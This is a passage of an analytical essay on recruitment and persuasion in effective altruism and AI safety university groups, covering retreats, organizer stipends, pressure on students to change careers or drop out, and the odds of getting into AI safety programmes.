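In Hawking's view, AI safety is a partial exception, because one person working on it full time is worth more than a hundred machine learning researchers who think it sounds important and do nothing. So it makes sense for an AI safety group to look for commitment. But Hawking also claimed, without offering evidence, that the very best AI safety researchers all have unusually good judgement. If so, a group that trades careful thinkers for more recruits could lose more than it gains. The trade might still be worth making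 if the field mostly needs competent engineers.

### Overworked organizers as another explanation

James, who worked for the Global Challenges Project, agreed with all of Hawking's advice to organizers but doubted his diagnosis. Hawking had blamed the practice of judging groups by how many highly engaged members they produced (a case of Goodhart's law). James thought most student groups were too small and chaotic to optimize well for anything. Their leaders had a few hours a week between university deadlines, and talking to people who already agreed was easier than arguing with people who didn't. He thought groups needed more resources so that organizers would have time for Alice.

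Both explanations predict that Alice gets less attention than Bob, but they have opposite implications for funders. If organizers neglect sceptics out of tiredness, money for staff should help. If they do it because they want recruits, the same money would pay for more neglect. James asked for examples of organizers who felt pressure to produce committed members, and others were describing something similar. In *community building solely as a tool for impact creates toxic communities*, ruthgrace (2022) wrote that organizers commonly sorted people into categories such as "newcomer" and "career-changer" and judged themselves by how far they moved people along.

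James had once been a fervent recruiter too, and remembered being confused and disheartened when people disagreed, or agreed and then did nothing. He told organizers that their job is to give people a chance to hear the ideas, not to make anyone join. An organizer who accepts that some will say no can have a more honest conversation. This is good advice, but hard to follow for someone who believes that the world is in danger and that every recruit counts.

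Other readers argued about how much EA's reputation mattered. A longtime organizer in Cambridge, England, who had a table near the EA stall at a fair for new students, heard about ten groups of three people say as they walked past that EA seemed like a cult. That is about 1% of the perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 visitors, counting only those who said it within earshot. Another reader saw little reason to change course because of a few sarcastic teenagers, and preferred to hear from capable people who shared EA's aims but had decided, after thinking hard about it, not to join.

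The same reader pointed out that Alice and Bob are speculation. It is just as easy to invent Cindy, an independent-minded sceptic who likes the EA stall because people there argue, and Dennis, an aimless believer who joins another club. This criticism is fair. Hawking's model explains how a group could lose its critics, but someone would have to compare the people who left with those who stayed to find out whether this happens.

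### Banerjee's year at Columbia

Banerjee became involved in EA in his first year at Columbia and loved it. He took the spring introductory course and asked the organizers how to do more. Three months after joining, he went to San Francisco for a conference, where he had about thirty one-to-one conversations, and then a retreat for group organizers. He went home believing that AI safety was the most important problem, and soon afterwards became the club's president.

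After several months and some rereading of EA's critics, including Hawking, he decided that he had been duped. People had rewarded him socially for saying that he cared about AI safety, and hardly anyone had asked him why. When he later expressed doubts, he had to explain himself.

By then he had done something similar to other students. At the end of a course he led, he asked the five participants what they thought was the world's most pressing problem. One chose climate change, two global health and two AI safety, although neither of the last two had any background in AI. He urged those two to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and did not follow up with the other three.

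Banerjee thought the course itself encouraged this sorting. It began with effective giving, differences between charities, and animals, then turned to threats to humanity's survival, the importance of future generations, and AI. In the next session participants gave their own opinions, though in his deliberately exaggerated description the discussion leader would lecture anyone who criticized EA. The last session covered conferences, retreats and other ways to get involved. Students most convinced by the early weeks could easily conclude that they didn't belong, while those who liked the weeks on AI stayed and led the next course.

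His caveat weakens the charge of persuasion. He suspected he was overestimating discussion leaders' influence, and that people become highly engaged mainly because they already saw the world in much the same way. The small change in career intentions at the University of British Columbia fits this view. If he is right, the course did more to select people than to change their minds. That would be less of a wrong to the students who stayed, but the group would be just as uniform, and its leaders could mistake agreement among like-minded people for evidence that the arguments were good.

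Several readers questioned the example of the five participants. Two out of five is a weak sign of groupthink, and people don't usually need a degree in climate science to decide that climate change matters most. Banerjee had said that newcomers should need less evidence to choose a mainstream cause, but one reader replied that this was only deference to a different group, society at large. Another suggested that a better test would be whether the two students could explain their reasons in their own words. The example is more convincing as evidence about Banerjee's behaviour. He followed up only with the students who had reached the approved answer, without needing a funder to set him a target.

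Jessica, who led CEA's university groups team at the time, told Banerjee that he was not alone and that her team had been thinking about the same issues. CEA questioned applicants on counterarguments, and one of its most common reasons for refusing to support a group was that the organizers agreed with EA's ideas without understanding them. This is stronger evidence than another complaint from a former member, because CEA had no interest in making its applicants look bad. It also suggests that CEA was rejecting some of these organizers before they could run a funded group.

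An organizer at the University of Waterloo, in Canada, recognized none of the problems Banerjee described. The group there ran no introductory course, paid nobody and spent its money on projects such as a cheap air purifier and a hackathon on AI governance. The organizer suggested "Columbia EA Needs Fixing" as a better title for Banerjee's account. But Waterloo had avoided the problems by leaving out most of what Banerjee criticized, so its example supports his advice at least as much as it contradicts his account.

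Someone who had helped restart another university's EA club reported an experience almost identical to Banerjee's. Nearly all of the club's regular members focused on AI safety, and the writer left because others were unwilling to discuss criticisms of it. The writer also felt sure that they could get money from CEA by pretending to prioritize AI safety, but never tested this.

### Retreats

Banerjee explained step by step how a retreat can change people's beliefs without giving them good reasons. A newcomer in an unfamiliar place doesn't want to stand out by disagreeing with the organizers. For five days, confident people make claims about subjects the newcomer knows little about. The schedule leaves no time to look up the counterarguments, so the newcomer has to take a lot on trust. Anyone who checks the claims afterwards starts from a strong belief that those impressive people were probably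 right.

The explanation is plausible, and another reader wrote that it matched their own retreat almost disconcertingly well. But Banerjee also organized a retreat, for students from Columbia, Cornell, New York University and Penn who had just finished an introductory course or were still taking one. He thought the atmosphere was good, but he convinced none of them to take EA seriously. He felt he had failed, though he knew convincing people was not supposed to be the goal. The two retreats suggest that the effect depends heavily on who attends. Banerjee was already in love with EA when he flew to the San Francisco retreat, and everyone there was committed enough to run a group or want to run one.

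Jessica apologized for his experience at a CEA event. She agreed that retreats can turn out very well or very badly, but rejected the idea that they work mainly by weakening people's judgement. She said students seldom have several free days to think about what to do with their lives, and that it helps to meet people who have taken an unusual path. Her own first retreats were intense and made her feel she didn't belong, but she was still glad she went. She went back to friends outside EA who argued with her about what she had heard.

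A former worker at the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught reasoning skills at residential workshops, was more worried. The workshops had deliberately used an intense atmosphere to make people open to changing their minds. The staff knew this was risky, and although many of them cared deeply about threats to humanity, they taught only ways of thinking and never argued for a cause. The former worker became much less keen on university groups after hearing that student retreats used a similar atmosphere to promote one conclusion.

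*Are we cooked?*, a student's diary of a more recent workshop, is unusually useful because it records the writer's opinions before and after. The MIT and Harvard AI safety groups ran the workshop for students from several universities over a weekend in March 2026. On the flight there, edwardf8, a student at Carnegie Mellon, wrote that AI companies were exaggerating the race between the United States and China to escape regulation, that working for those companies was of doubtful value, and that students should build solid foundations and not drop out, because the world would not end within five years.

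Much of what followed fits Banerjee's description. On the Saturday, the student talked about AI from 10 a.m. until 5 a.m. the next day. Speakers stressed that AI might automate research within two or three years, and an academic gave only one of that day's many talks. The student had always wanted an academic career and hadn't expected much resistance to the idea, but met some. After the first day, a job at OpenAI no longer seemed wrong in itself. The student felt "alone" for several days after the workshop, and learned that others who attend these events often feel the same.

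edwardf8's plans hardly changed, however. The student came away taking the rapid automation of research more seriously, but still intended to go to graduate school, and still favoured strong regulation and thought the community paid too little attention to slower kinds of disaster. The student had argued with people all weekend and found that many of them agreed about regulation. The only professor who spoke gave advice that is sensible on any view of AI, which was to wait to start a PhD until there was something the student felt compelled to teach others.

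This is only one student, who self-describes as stubborn. Someone without existing plans might have reacted more as Banerjee did. The student's experience still shows that a participant could disagree openly at such an event. Organizers could easily ask everyone to write down their opinions beforehand and again a month later, when the excitement has worn off.

### Whether pay distorts judgement

Banerjee called his pay as an organizer outrageous. He didn't think it made him take the role more seriously, and he doubted that it led other organizers to work many more hours, since most came from wealthy families. He expected Columbia's newspaper to write a hostile article if it found out about the pay. He suggested paying only organizers with financial need, or cutting the rate sharply.

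Another organizer had the opposite experience. Before receiving funding, this organizer saw running the group as a distraction from more important things, but afterwards at least doubled the time spent on it and felt a duty to do it well. Open Philanthropy's later survey of the organizers it funded also found that stipends increased hours and motivation on average. Banerjee may have been someone who would have worked just as hard without pay.

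More hours help only if the organizer uses them well, and two readers disagreed about whether pay could make organizers worse. One, a former Columbia student, argued that if running a club pays much better than other campus jobs, it attracts people who want the money. A company can deal with this by measuring performance and firing people, but a student club can do neither very well. The other reader answered that organizers applied to the funder individually and had to pass an interview, and that someone interested only in money would have to spend months in the club before hearing about the grants.

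The other argument is more worrying because it applies to sincere people. An organizer who expects more money for promoting AI safety than for promoting EA in general will tend to talk more about AI safety. People dislike saying things they don't quite believe, so the organizer may gradually come to believe them. The reader who made this argument thought the danger probably grows with the amount of money. If many paid organizers later take jobs in the field, they bring the bias with them. Nobody has tested this, and testing it would be difficult because the people who already care most about AI safety are also the most likely to apply for money to promote it.

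Readers also disagreed about whether paying the leaders of a student club is strange. The organizer whose hours had doubled knew of environmental and Christian groups on campus that paid students or interns. Another reader compared organizers to university chaplains, whom universities and churches pay to teach and advise students. Someone replied that a chaplain usually needs years of expensive training and earns no more than similar graduates, so hardly anyone does it for the money. It is also obvious to students that a chaplain is doing a job, whereas an undergraduate organizer looks like a volunteer.

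Jessica was sympathetic to paying according to need but thought need was hard to check. CEA, which also paid some stipends, had made organizers ask for them and held back part of the money until the end of the semester. Jessica had done this work as a student and had accepted pay when it replaced other part-time jobs, then declined it in her last semester, when she no longer needed it. Open Philanthropy has since stopped paying undergraduates, which removed most of the problem from AI safety groups but also ended the help for students who needed the money.

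### A separate movement for AI safety

Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found EA, gave the most ambitious reply to Banerjee. He too had felt social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI, and worried about how different his beliefs would be if he were around other people. He thought part of the difficulty was that a group can hardly search for the truth and try to change the world at the same time. To someone who expects catastrophe soon, a colleague who disagrees is useless at best and may be spreading dangerous misinformation.

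He proposed that AI safety should have its own movement. EA could then return to asking how to do the most good, with AI as one possible answer, and AI safety could recruit people who had no interest in that wider question. Some readers objected that a split would reduce the variety of opinion on each side, or that people who had come to AI safety through EA should not have to leave EA. Another reader suggested that AI safety might be better off without a movement, as most global health work is, because this would avoid much of the groupthink.

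By 2022, AI safety organizing had begun to separate from effective altruism (EA) outreach on some campuses. *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team* (2022) distinguished the new group from existing EA outreach at Harvard and reported that nearly all its active members were seriously considering careers in AI safety. *AI safety field building vs EA CB* (2023), where "CB" means community building, argued that at universities with both kinds of group, the AI safety group drew more engagement, and from people with more relevant skills. MacAskill observed in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) that AI safety groups were often displacing EA groups at universities.

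Keeping AI safety groups separate from EA clubs addresses one of Banerjee's complaints. In one reader's summary, EA clubs presented themselves as helping students find their own answer, then steered them towards an approved one. A club with AI safety in its name makes no such promise, so a student who hears three weeks of arguments about AI has no reason to feel tricked.

Hawking's complaints about EA groups also apply to AI safety groups, whose organizers can just as easily ignore an objection, keep undisclosed notes or lose interest in a doubtful student. These organizers may even meet less resistance, because nobody attends their groups for global health. Hawking also said groups should be careful about pursuing high engagement, which supporters give as the main sign of success.

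### Career clubs, recruiting and time for skills

Organizers have proposed three main alternatives to a club that tries to win people over. The first is to offer students something they already want. A student who had handled marketing for Columbia's EA group recalled that a handsome poster inviting people to talk about AI drew applicants, but not talented machine learning students. The proposed model was Machine Learning at Berkeley, a club of about 50 students who each spent 15 hours a week on courses and projects. It accepted around 7% of applicants and paid nobody, including its organizers, and some of its projects became published papers. At the University of Southern California, organizers were trying a course that combined the arguments about AI risk with many technical projects. In its first semester, it attracted 30 students with strong machine learning backgrounds.

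An Oxford organizer objected that machine learning students are so keen to do research that many would join to work on making AI more powerful, and the group would be training them for it. Oxford therefore put its AI safety course first, as a filter. The former Columbia student suggested using a demanding technical training stage as the filter instead, and added that the social atmosphere, with frequent talk of AI risk and researchers invited to dinner, might do most of the filtering. But this would bring back what Hawking had warned against, groups where people earn friendship and respect by saying that AI safety is a big deal.

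Projects also take more time and supervision than discussions. Organizers of the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative mentored six student projects, and the group expects a publishable result from only two. Students and mentors both ran short of time, and people found it easy to agree to a project and then put in little effort. Lucy and Josh, whose students at British Columbia mostly ignored the optional projects, think they could have made a project compulsory and said so at the start. Shorter tasks may work better. Yixiong and Parv report that at a Georgia Tech hackathon in which students tested language models, about half of the people who submitted an entry in the AI safety category later took the introductory course or became engaged members. Those students had chosen to do some of the work before anyone tried to convince them it was important, though they were probably already more interested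 than most.

Policy groups can follow the same model. *Reflections on building an AI policy student group* describes a club that started at George Washington University in January 2026. It offers lectures, workshops, site visits and a policy writing programme to prepare students for jobs. Its founder believes the club has made several students substantially more likely to go into AI policy, though this is an impression after one semester. Students who come to learn how to write a policy brief will learn that skill whether or not the club changes their minds about AI.

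**Recruiting in place of community.** A second proposal, from 2022, was that organizers who cared mainly about AI safety should leave their clubs and build a recruiting service. Fewer than 1% of a club's members would ever get jobs in the field, the argument went, which would make a community hard to sustain. Two AI safety employers had recently received about a hundred applicants for each technical job, most of them underqualified. National courses and skills workshops could prepare people for those jobs with far less work by student organizers.

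An organizer at Georgia Tech disagreed, arguing that a low acceptance rate showed only that many unsuitable people had applied, because the employers' advertisements had asked for little more than enthusiasm and broad knowledge. Ordinary AI clubs do well even though good AI jobs are hard to get, and the organizer saw no reason why an AI safety club should be different. Georgia Tech's later results support this view. A recruiting service would have the advantage of a clear purpose, since students expect a recruiter to want something from them but don't expect this of a friend from a club. But a recruiter would have even less reason than a club to spend an evening with someone who disagrees.

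The third proposal, that organizers should spend less time growing their groups and more time learning, came from Emma Williamson. She was a Stanford student organizing full time for a summer, according to *All of emma-w1's Comments + Replies*. Williamson estimated that over 60% of university organizers spent more than 70-80% of their EA time on marketing, which she defined broadly enough to include booking rooms and explaining to others how to market EA. She thought the share should be less than half. Her estimate is rough because it came from asking some organizers to do a calculation that took about five minutes.

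Her reasoning resembles Hawking's account of compounding. New members copy what the leaders do, so a group whose leaders mostly recruit will produce recruiters, and it may look like a Ponzi scheme from outside. She advises organizers to choose something they want to learn anyway, such as reading a research report closely or entering a forecasting contest, and invite others to join them. The Harvard and MIT organizers expressed a related regret in *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022), where they wrote that they had focused too much on introductory courses, at the expense of engineering practice and advanced reading groups.

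Several experienced organizers thought Williamson had gone too far. A new group needs at least three committed people before it can do much learning together, and it has to find them. A newcomer who walks into a discussion of a technical report will probably not return. One commenter argued that someone who organizes for 15 hours a week achieves more than three times as much as someone who does it for five, and that recruiting well may be the most useful thing a student ever does. They discussed a compromise in which two or three people would concentrate on outreach while the others worked on something else. Newcomers could then at least meet members who were not trying to recruit anyone.

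### How far the complaints apply to AI safety groups

Hawking's examples are friends and acquaintances, mostly at British universities. Banerjee knew one club well and had talked to organizers at other selective American universities. The people who replied had chosen to read a long argument about student groups, so their agreement cannot show how common the problems were. Hardly any of them were writing from less selective universities, and one reader asked whether EA had any groups at community colleges or historically Black colleges. So these accounts can't show whether persuasion was worse at elite universities, though it may have been, simply because the groups there had more money for retreats and staff.

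Some of the criticism was about AI safety groups from the start. In August 2023 one writer noted that many of the field's recruiters were not experts in AI and might repeat impressive claims without knowing the objections. They might, for example, cite researchers' alarming estimates of the probability of catastrophe without mentioning how widely researchers disagree. Participants could skim the reading and leave believing the conclusion without understanding the argument. The writer suggested modest remedies, such as reading together during meetings, asking someone to summarize the argument before discussing it, and no longer treating persuasion as the purpose of a conversation. Many groups now read together during meetings.

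More recent accounts by AI safety organizers describe different regrets. *Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group*, by a former head of Oxford's group, covers practical problems and doesn't mention pushing people too hard. The author took the job because nobody else seemed willing to, tried to serve philosophers, economists and engineers at once, and felt stressed and incompetent for most of the year. Members thought research was more prestigious than organizing, so there was hardly anyone to take over. The author also kept the previous year's plan without examining it, assuming that cleverer people had already worked it out.

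This account is the clearest support for James's view that most groups are too disorganized to be good at manipulating anyone. It also contains a smaller version of Banerjee's complaint, since the author had deferred to others about how to run the group, much as Banerjee had about AI. The Oxford plan relied on self-selection. Talks and social events attracted people, those who were interested chose a reading group or a research project, and the organizers then tried to speed up their careers.

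The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative is much more open about wanting to change students' plans. In 2026 it advised other groups to identify promising people during the course and spend organizers' time on them, because people need frequent contact before they consider switching careers. It also advised organizers to recommend these students for projects and workshops, tell them they would make good organizers, and end every event by asking members to do something next. The group's leaders hold about four one-to-one talks a week with new people.

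Hawking would probably dislike much of this, but the group's idea of a promising student is closer to Alice than to Bob. Among other things, it looks for students who change their minds in response to evidence, reason from first principles and are aware of uncertainty. An organizer who really selects for those qualities will keep some sceptics. But an organizer may judge clear thinking partly by whether it leads to the organizer's own conclusion, and a student would find it hard to tell if this was happening.

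The group also plans to spend less of its course on technical papers and more on strategy and the reasons for working on AI safety. Its organizers say technical talks were too narrow for most of the audience. Students deciding on a career need to hear those reasons, but arguments about strategy are harder for a beginner to check than a result in a paper, so the choice of readings matters more. Harvard's group, AISST, says its technical course covers research papers and leaves governance to a separate course.

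None of these recent accounts mentions scripts or secret notes, but they still describe concentrated attention, workshops and pressure towards particular jobs. Some organizers now openly recommend concentrated attention and workshops. Practice varies between campuses. A Carnegie Mellon student, edwardf8, reports that the AI safety club there rarely discusses the possibility of catastrophe in the next few years. The student first heard such talk in person at the workshop in Massachusetts.

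The lack of new complaints like Banerjee's is only weak evidence that things have improved. He was a former president with a full year of inside knowledge, and someone asked him to write. A student who attends two sessions, raises an objection and never comes back has much less to tell and no particular reason to publish it. Some of the students who dropped out of Georgia Tech's technical courses were surely busy or bored, but the organizers' published account doesn't include the students' own reasons.

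## Evidence on career pressure: students who change or drop their plans

Students who drift away from a group rarely explain why, but some who rearranged their degrees for AI safety, or thought about leaving university for it, have written about the experience. Some were considering advice to change subject or job, and some were considering advice to leave university. Suggesting that a student drop out is very different from suggesting a statistics course. Other students describe an urgency that nobody had put to them as advice, so a club can make students feel late even if nobody there tells them to change their plans.

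### Changes of subject, course and job

In *College life with short AGI timelines*, a recent Harvard graduate describes building a degree around AI safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Between the first and last years of college, the graduate's median forecast for AGI fell from 20 years away to three. The graduate designed a special major because computer science and statistics had too many time-consuming requirements that seemed irrelevant to AI safety, and estimates that this freed hundreds of hours for AI safety. The graduate also avoided nearly all courses with heavy problem sets, except obviously useful ones such as linear algebra, and spent the time on supervised research, field-building and part-time work.

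The graduate, whose plan succeeded, mildly regrets not taking more advanced statistics, because their work often needs it. A student who made the same choices but found no job in AI safety would have a degree that employers outside the field might not recognize.

After one semester at Harvard, Adam Kaufman wrote in *All of Adam Kaufman's Comments + Replies* that he had arrived intending to study physics but now thought AI safety much more important and exciting. He called Harvard's AI safety group a wonderful community. He also asked other readers how a first-year who was not optimistic about the future should spend his time. One advised him to learn the basics of AI safety and campaign for a worldwide halt to AGI development, but did not suggest leaving college. Another said they would tell their own children to stay in college, switch to computer science and take every AI course on offer.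 Kaufman later joined Redwood Research through MATS.

A Canadian who had just finished a computer science degree commented on the Harvard graduate's essay and was less sure that the time had been well spent. They had found the mathematics valuable and the computer science much less so. They also found a degree easier to explain to relatives who did not believe AI was an immediate danger. They had tried to interest the university's AI club in safety and considered this mostly a mistake, since most members saw machine learning as a career skill. When they commented, they were living on savings and applying for fellowships.

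*The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, written by organizers in early 2025, recommends that groups concentrate on graduate students and skilled researchers who could make a difference within two or three years. It suggests pointing technically able students who would need longer towards policy, where there is less existing research to learn. One commenter thought this undervalued undergraduates, arguing that people with little experience in AI safety have often done some of the field's best work.

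The essay also advises organizers who already do useful research not to give it up for more organizing. Another commenter went further and regretted much of the time they had spent starting an AI safety club in college, because it took time away from building skills.

People who already have careers face a similar choice. In one online exchange, a reader asked why someone with ten years' experience in public health or feeding the homeless should move to AI safety. The respondent said that not everyone should, but that capable people should seriously consider it even if their present work seems good enough, and mentioned two doctors from public health who now do exceptional work on AI risk. Two successes can show that such a move is possible, but nobody had estimated how much good these people would have done by staying, which is what the reader had asked about.

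### Students who leave university

The Harvard graduate says around ten students in Boston dropped out or took leave because of AGI in three years, and expects many more to do so. The graduate also says more than 100 students there are considering work in AI safety. If all ten came from a group of about that size, roughly 3% left or took leave each year. The real share could be lower, since the graduate doesn't say how many came back, or how many left for AI companies or start-ups unrelated to safety. The graduate would probably have left by the third year too, but was an international student and needed a degree to stay in the United States.

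Kairos also reports that many more of its most promising participants are making "highly risky lateral moves" into the field, such as leaving university for direct work or leaving well-paid jobs to study AI safety intensively. The remark is in a footnote explaining why participants now start contributing sooner. Kairos doesn't say how many left university or what happened to them. The remark is still useful evidence because Kairos sees hundreds of participants and had no obvious reason to volunteer that some were taking large risks.

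*Arguments for and against me dropping out*, a 2026 essay by a student who had just finished a first year at Georgia Tech, describes engagement with university on a scale from full to none. The student's engagement was about 65% in the first semester and 40% in the second, when organizing and AI safety began to come before coursework. The student planned to take one class the next semester, or about 15%, so the alternative to dropping out was to stay enrolled but mostly disengaged.

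The student's main reasons for leaving were forecasts that advanced AI would arrive soon, the quality of the teaching, a belief that they were already good at the work, and the time leaving would free. Atlanta is also far from Berkeley and Washington, where most of the field meets. The reasons for staying were that the student had taken no very demanding courses, had responsibilities on campus, and might not be mature enough to contribute much in the long run. The student also wanted to work as a generalist but had no definite job to go to. At the end of the essay the student was still undecided and planned to decide by 2027.

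In a podcast interview published on 24 November 2026, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the best thing for a promising student is to drop out and join an AI lab now. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI researcher suggests dropping out of university for AI*, Brown called this his most controversial opinion and said that he had hired people who left university before completing their final year, and that they had performed exceptionally well. He would not have seen how things went for students who left and were not hired. He also works for a company that competes for promising students. Because he was talking about AI labs in general, his remarks are not evidence about student groups, but they show that students can also hear advice to leave university from outside the AI safety community.

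A few people who left their degrees have said they were glad they did. A commenter on *Announcing Effective Dropouts* had stopped working on a degree about a year earlier and felt very good about it, since finishing would have meant another miserable year for a credential. The commenter now writes about EA. Another person left college after the first year to work at a start-up and called it a great experience. After about two years, they realized that AI safety would require more formal training and transferred to a different university that suited them better. People who regretted leaving may be less willing to say so in public.

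### Urgency without advice

The Georgia Tech student often feels a need to act quickly because there is no time to sit around and think, but calls their own belief in short timelines "pretty unprincipled". The student therefore feels more urgency than they can justify, as one would expect if some of it came from other people. Nobody in the essay tells the student to leave, but a friend who read a draft wrote of a "general push" towards nontechnical work in AI safety, and said the student need not give up learning computer science because of it.

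A club's need for volunteers can add to this. The student put coursework aside partly for organizing, which new undergraduate organizers have usually done unpaid since 2025. An organizer who works hard for the club may fall behind in class and then feel that the degree is less worth finishing, although no one intended this.

Friends can have the same effect, and students may be grateful for it. The Harvard graduate's friends formed a close group around making AGI go well, kept one another on track and helped one another get jobs. The graduate once spent ten seconds writing a message that told a friend to apply to MATS, and considers it one of the most useful things they ever did. A student who has begun to doubt the whole plan might find it hard to say so in such a group. But the graduate also asked friends who wanted to leave university what they would do next, and hesitated to encourage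 those without an answer, so friendships that make leaving seem normal can also keep someone from leaving too early.

The 2025 strategy essay predicted that students would become more distressed as AI improved, because they would be doing coursework while fearing that they and everyone they love might die soon. It warned that urgency combined with powerlessness leads to burnout, and suggested that emotional support could become a group's most important function. It recommended social events unrelated to AI, personal check-ins and leaders who visibly take breaks. The essay gave no figures on how many students were distressed.

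These accounts can't separate social pressure from an honest response to an alarming belief. Someone who expects catastrophe in three years will feel hurried even with no friends in the field. A club could learn something by asking members privately, before and after a term, what they would do if nobody else in the club would find out. The Carnegie Mellon student who kept plans for an academic career despite resistance at a workshop did something similar in a diary.

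### Why a degree might be worth less

The 2025 essay argues that field-building is "on a deadline". It predicts that once AI can do 99% of the jobs that people currently do remotely, AI will also do any alignment research, and human safety researchers will be largely obsolete. People who enter the field after that point would have missed most of the work.

The Harvard graduate applied the same reasoning to single courses. A course that takes 10 hours a week for 15 weeks uses 150 hours, or about 0.2% of a 40-year career at 2,000 hours a year. If the career will last only five years, the course takes 1.5% of it, and its benefits have less time to accumulate.

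If AI takes over the work after a certain number of years, a student with two years of university left gains two years of work by leaving now. Finishing the degree is worthwhile only if it makes the student enough more productive in the remaining time to make up for those two years.

| Years until AI takes over the work | Gain in yearly output the degree must bring, if a student who leaves starts work at once | The same, if a student who leaves takes a year to find a job |
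|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200% | 100% |
| 5 | 67% | 33% |
| 10 | 25% | 13% |
| 20 | 11% | 6% |

Hardly any degree could pass this test with three years left, but an ordinary one might with twenty. The table assumes, however, that both students get a job and that the graduate starts on the day of graduation. Suppose instead that the degree affects only the chance of being hired, and that a student who leaves needs a year to find work. With five years left, leaving is then better only if the student's chance of getting a job without the degree is at least three-quarters of the chance with it. This is easily true for someone who already has an offer, but it may well not be for someone who plans to study alone and then look for work.

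One commenter on the Harvard graduate's essay questioned its conclusion even for short careers. The commenter argued that if a few outstanding results matter far more than a steady supply of ordinary ones, a person might do best to spend half their time on difficult theory of uncertain relevance. The commenter thought college would not offer enough of that theory, so the argument supports more study but not necessarily a degree.

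### Uncertain forecasts and who pays

Much depends on the forecast, and forecasts vary widely. In November 2023 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster of AI progress, gave a median of 13 years until remote jobs are automated, though Cotra later found that AI was improving faster than expected on long tasks. The 2025 essay compares the 13-year forecast with Daniel Kokotajlo's much shorter one, which had a median of 2027. In *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI development*, a computer science student due to graduate in 2028 cited one prediction site that gave a 48% chance of AGI before 2028 and another with a median of 2030. The student was considering dropping out or changing major, and could not finish a PhD before 2031.

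Even under Kokotajlo's forecast, a student has a substantial chance of finishing a degree and working for several years before such a system arrives. In early 2025, the forecast gave a 38% chance of arrival in 2025 or 2026, 28% in 2027 to 2030, 10% in 2031 to 2035, and 24% later or never. No such system arrived in 2025 or 2026. If the other probabilities keep their proportions, there is now a 45% chance that it arrives by the end of 2030 and a 39% chance that it does not arrive by 2035, which would give a student who began in autumn 2026 and finished in 2030 at least five years of work. Kokotajlo might not update in this simple way, but a student who plans only for the median ignores a large part of the forecast.

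People's own forecasts can also change in less time than it takes to finish a degree. The Harvard graduate's forecast fell from 20 years to three during college, then rose to five. A student who left because of a three-year forecast might revise it within a year, and universities differ in how easily they readmit students.

A reply in *Should i drop uni, because of AI?* recommends making the decision for the futures in which it matters more. The argument is that if civilization really will collapse in two or three years, skipping university is hardly an overreaction, but it won't achieve much either. This is convincing for a first-year student with no job offer, who could do little in two years whether enrolled or not. It is weaker for a student who could start a useful job next month, because that student's choice matters most if time is short.

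A respectable degree also keeps the ordinary recruiting routes open if AI changes the world more slowly than expected, as a reader who doubted short timelines pointed out in a comment on the Georgia Tech student's essay. The reader suggested an easier major, which might take about 15 hours a week and leave time for AI safety. Someone answering the student graduating in 2028 added that a degree may become a more valuable signal because AI makes it harder for employers to tell applicants apart with test assignments. Another writer, who admitted the evidence was weak, thought that many AI policy organizations avoid hiring people without degrees for fear of looking unserious.

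People who encourage a student to hurry don't share the losses if the decision goes badly. Suppose ten students leave university and three of them get jobs in AI safety. A programme can report three career changes, while the other seven people have lost time, money and perhaps a scholarship. Even a funder who thinks three new researchers justify the total losses should notice that the seven bear much of them. A programme could take on some of this risk by paying people for long enough to find another job, or reduce it by scheduling its training outside term time.

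### The chances of getting in

Whether it makes sense for students to hurry also depends on whether they can get a place. The most recent acceptance rates for some of the main programmes vary widely.

| Programme | Acceptance rate | Does it require leaving university? |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's five-day introductory course (March 2025) | about 60-70% | No |
| BlueDot's policy course (March 2025) | 47% | No |
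| BlueDot's alignment course (March 2025) | 28% | No |
| SPAR (2026) | a little over 8% | No, it is part-time |
| MATS (summer 2026) | about 5.5% | Not usually, for a 12-week summer round |

BlueDot's acceptance rates may have fallen since 2025, as interest in AI safety has grown. The programmes easiest to get into are also the easiest to combine with a degree, so a student rarely has to drop out to try them. Research with SPAR or a summer at MATS would also be a good test of whether a student likes the work and is good at it.

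Jobs and longer fellowships are hard to get. 80,000 Hours reports that some AI safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants, and a fellowship in Cape Town accepted about 1 in 100. A 2025 review found that the few full-time fellowships for people who did not want to be researchers accepted at most 2% of applicants. Its author had completed a selective programme for school pupils and expected the next step to be fairly easy, but spent six months applying for fellowships without success. Many rejected applicants are good enough. Soon after founding Apollo Research in 2023, Marius Hobbhahn guessed that there were 2 to 20 times as many suitable people as places, depending on how much training an employer would provide.

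Generalist work may be hard for beginners to enter, even though Kairos thinks generalists are now scarcer than researchers. In a small set of interviews with AI safety organizations in 2026, several people said that the field mainly lacked senior staff with years of experience in management, policy or operations, and that there might be no shortage of keen beginners. Most of the organizations usually hired for these roles through personal connections. This should worry the Georgia Tech student, who hoped to do generalist work after one year of university, though a student organizer may have better connections than most beginners.

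Multiplying the acceptance rates together is a poor way to estimate a student's prospects, because people can skip stages, apply again and apply for several jobs. It also treats someone who has finished MATS as no more likely to get a job than any other applicant. With rates of 28% for BlueDot's alignment course, 8.3% for SPAR, 5.5% for MATS and 1% for a job, the chance of passing all four would be about 1 in 78,000, and the field would have needed 78 million applicants to fill its first thousand jobs.

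The number of applicants per job exaggerates the competition in another way. Suppose 300 people are looking for 30 jobs and each applies for ten of them. Each job gets 100 applicants on average, which suggests a 1% chance of being hired, but one person in ten gets a job.

Students can make the opposite mistake by assuming that enough applications will eventually work. If three programmes each accept 8% of applicants and their decisions are independent, a student who applies to all three has a 22% chance of at least one place. But programmes look for many of the same qualities, so a student rejected by one is more likely to be rejected by the next. In an invented example, the average acceptance rate would still be 8% if a tenth of applicants were strong and had a 50% chance at each programme, while the rest had a 3.3% chance.

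| Applicant | Chance at each programme | At least one place from three applications | At least one place from six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Other | 3.3% | 10% | 18% |
| Average of all applicants | 8% | 17% | 26% |
| Treating every result as independent | 8% | 22% | 39% |

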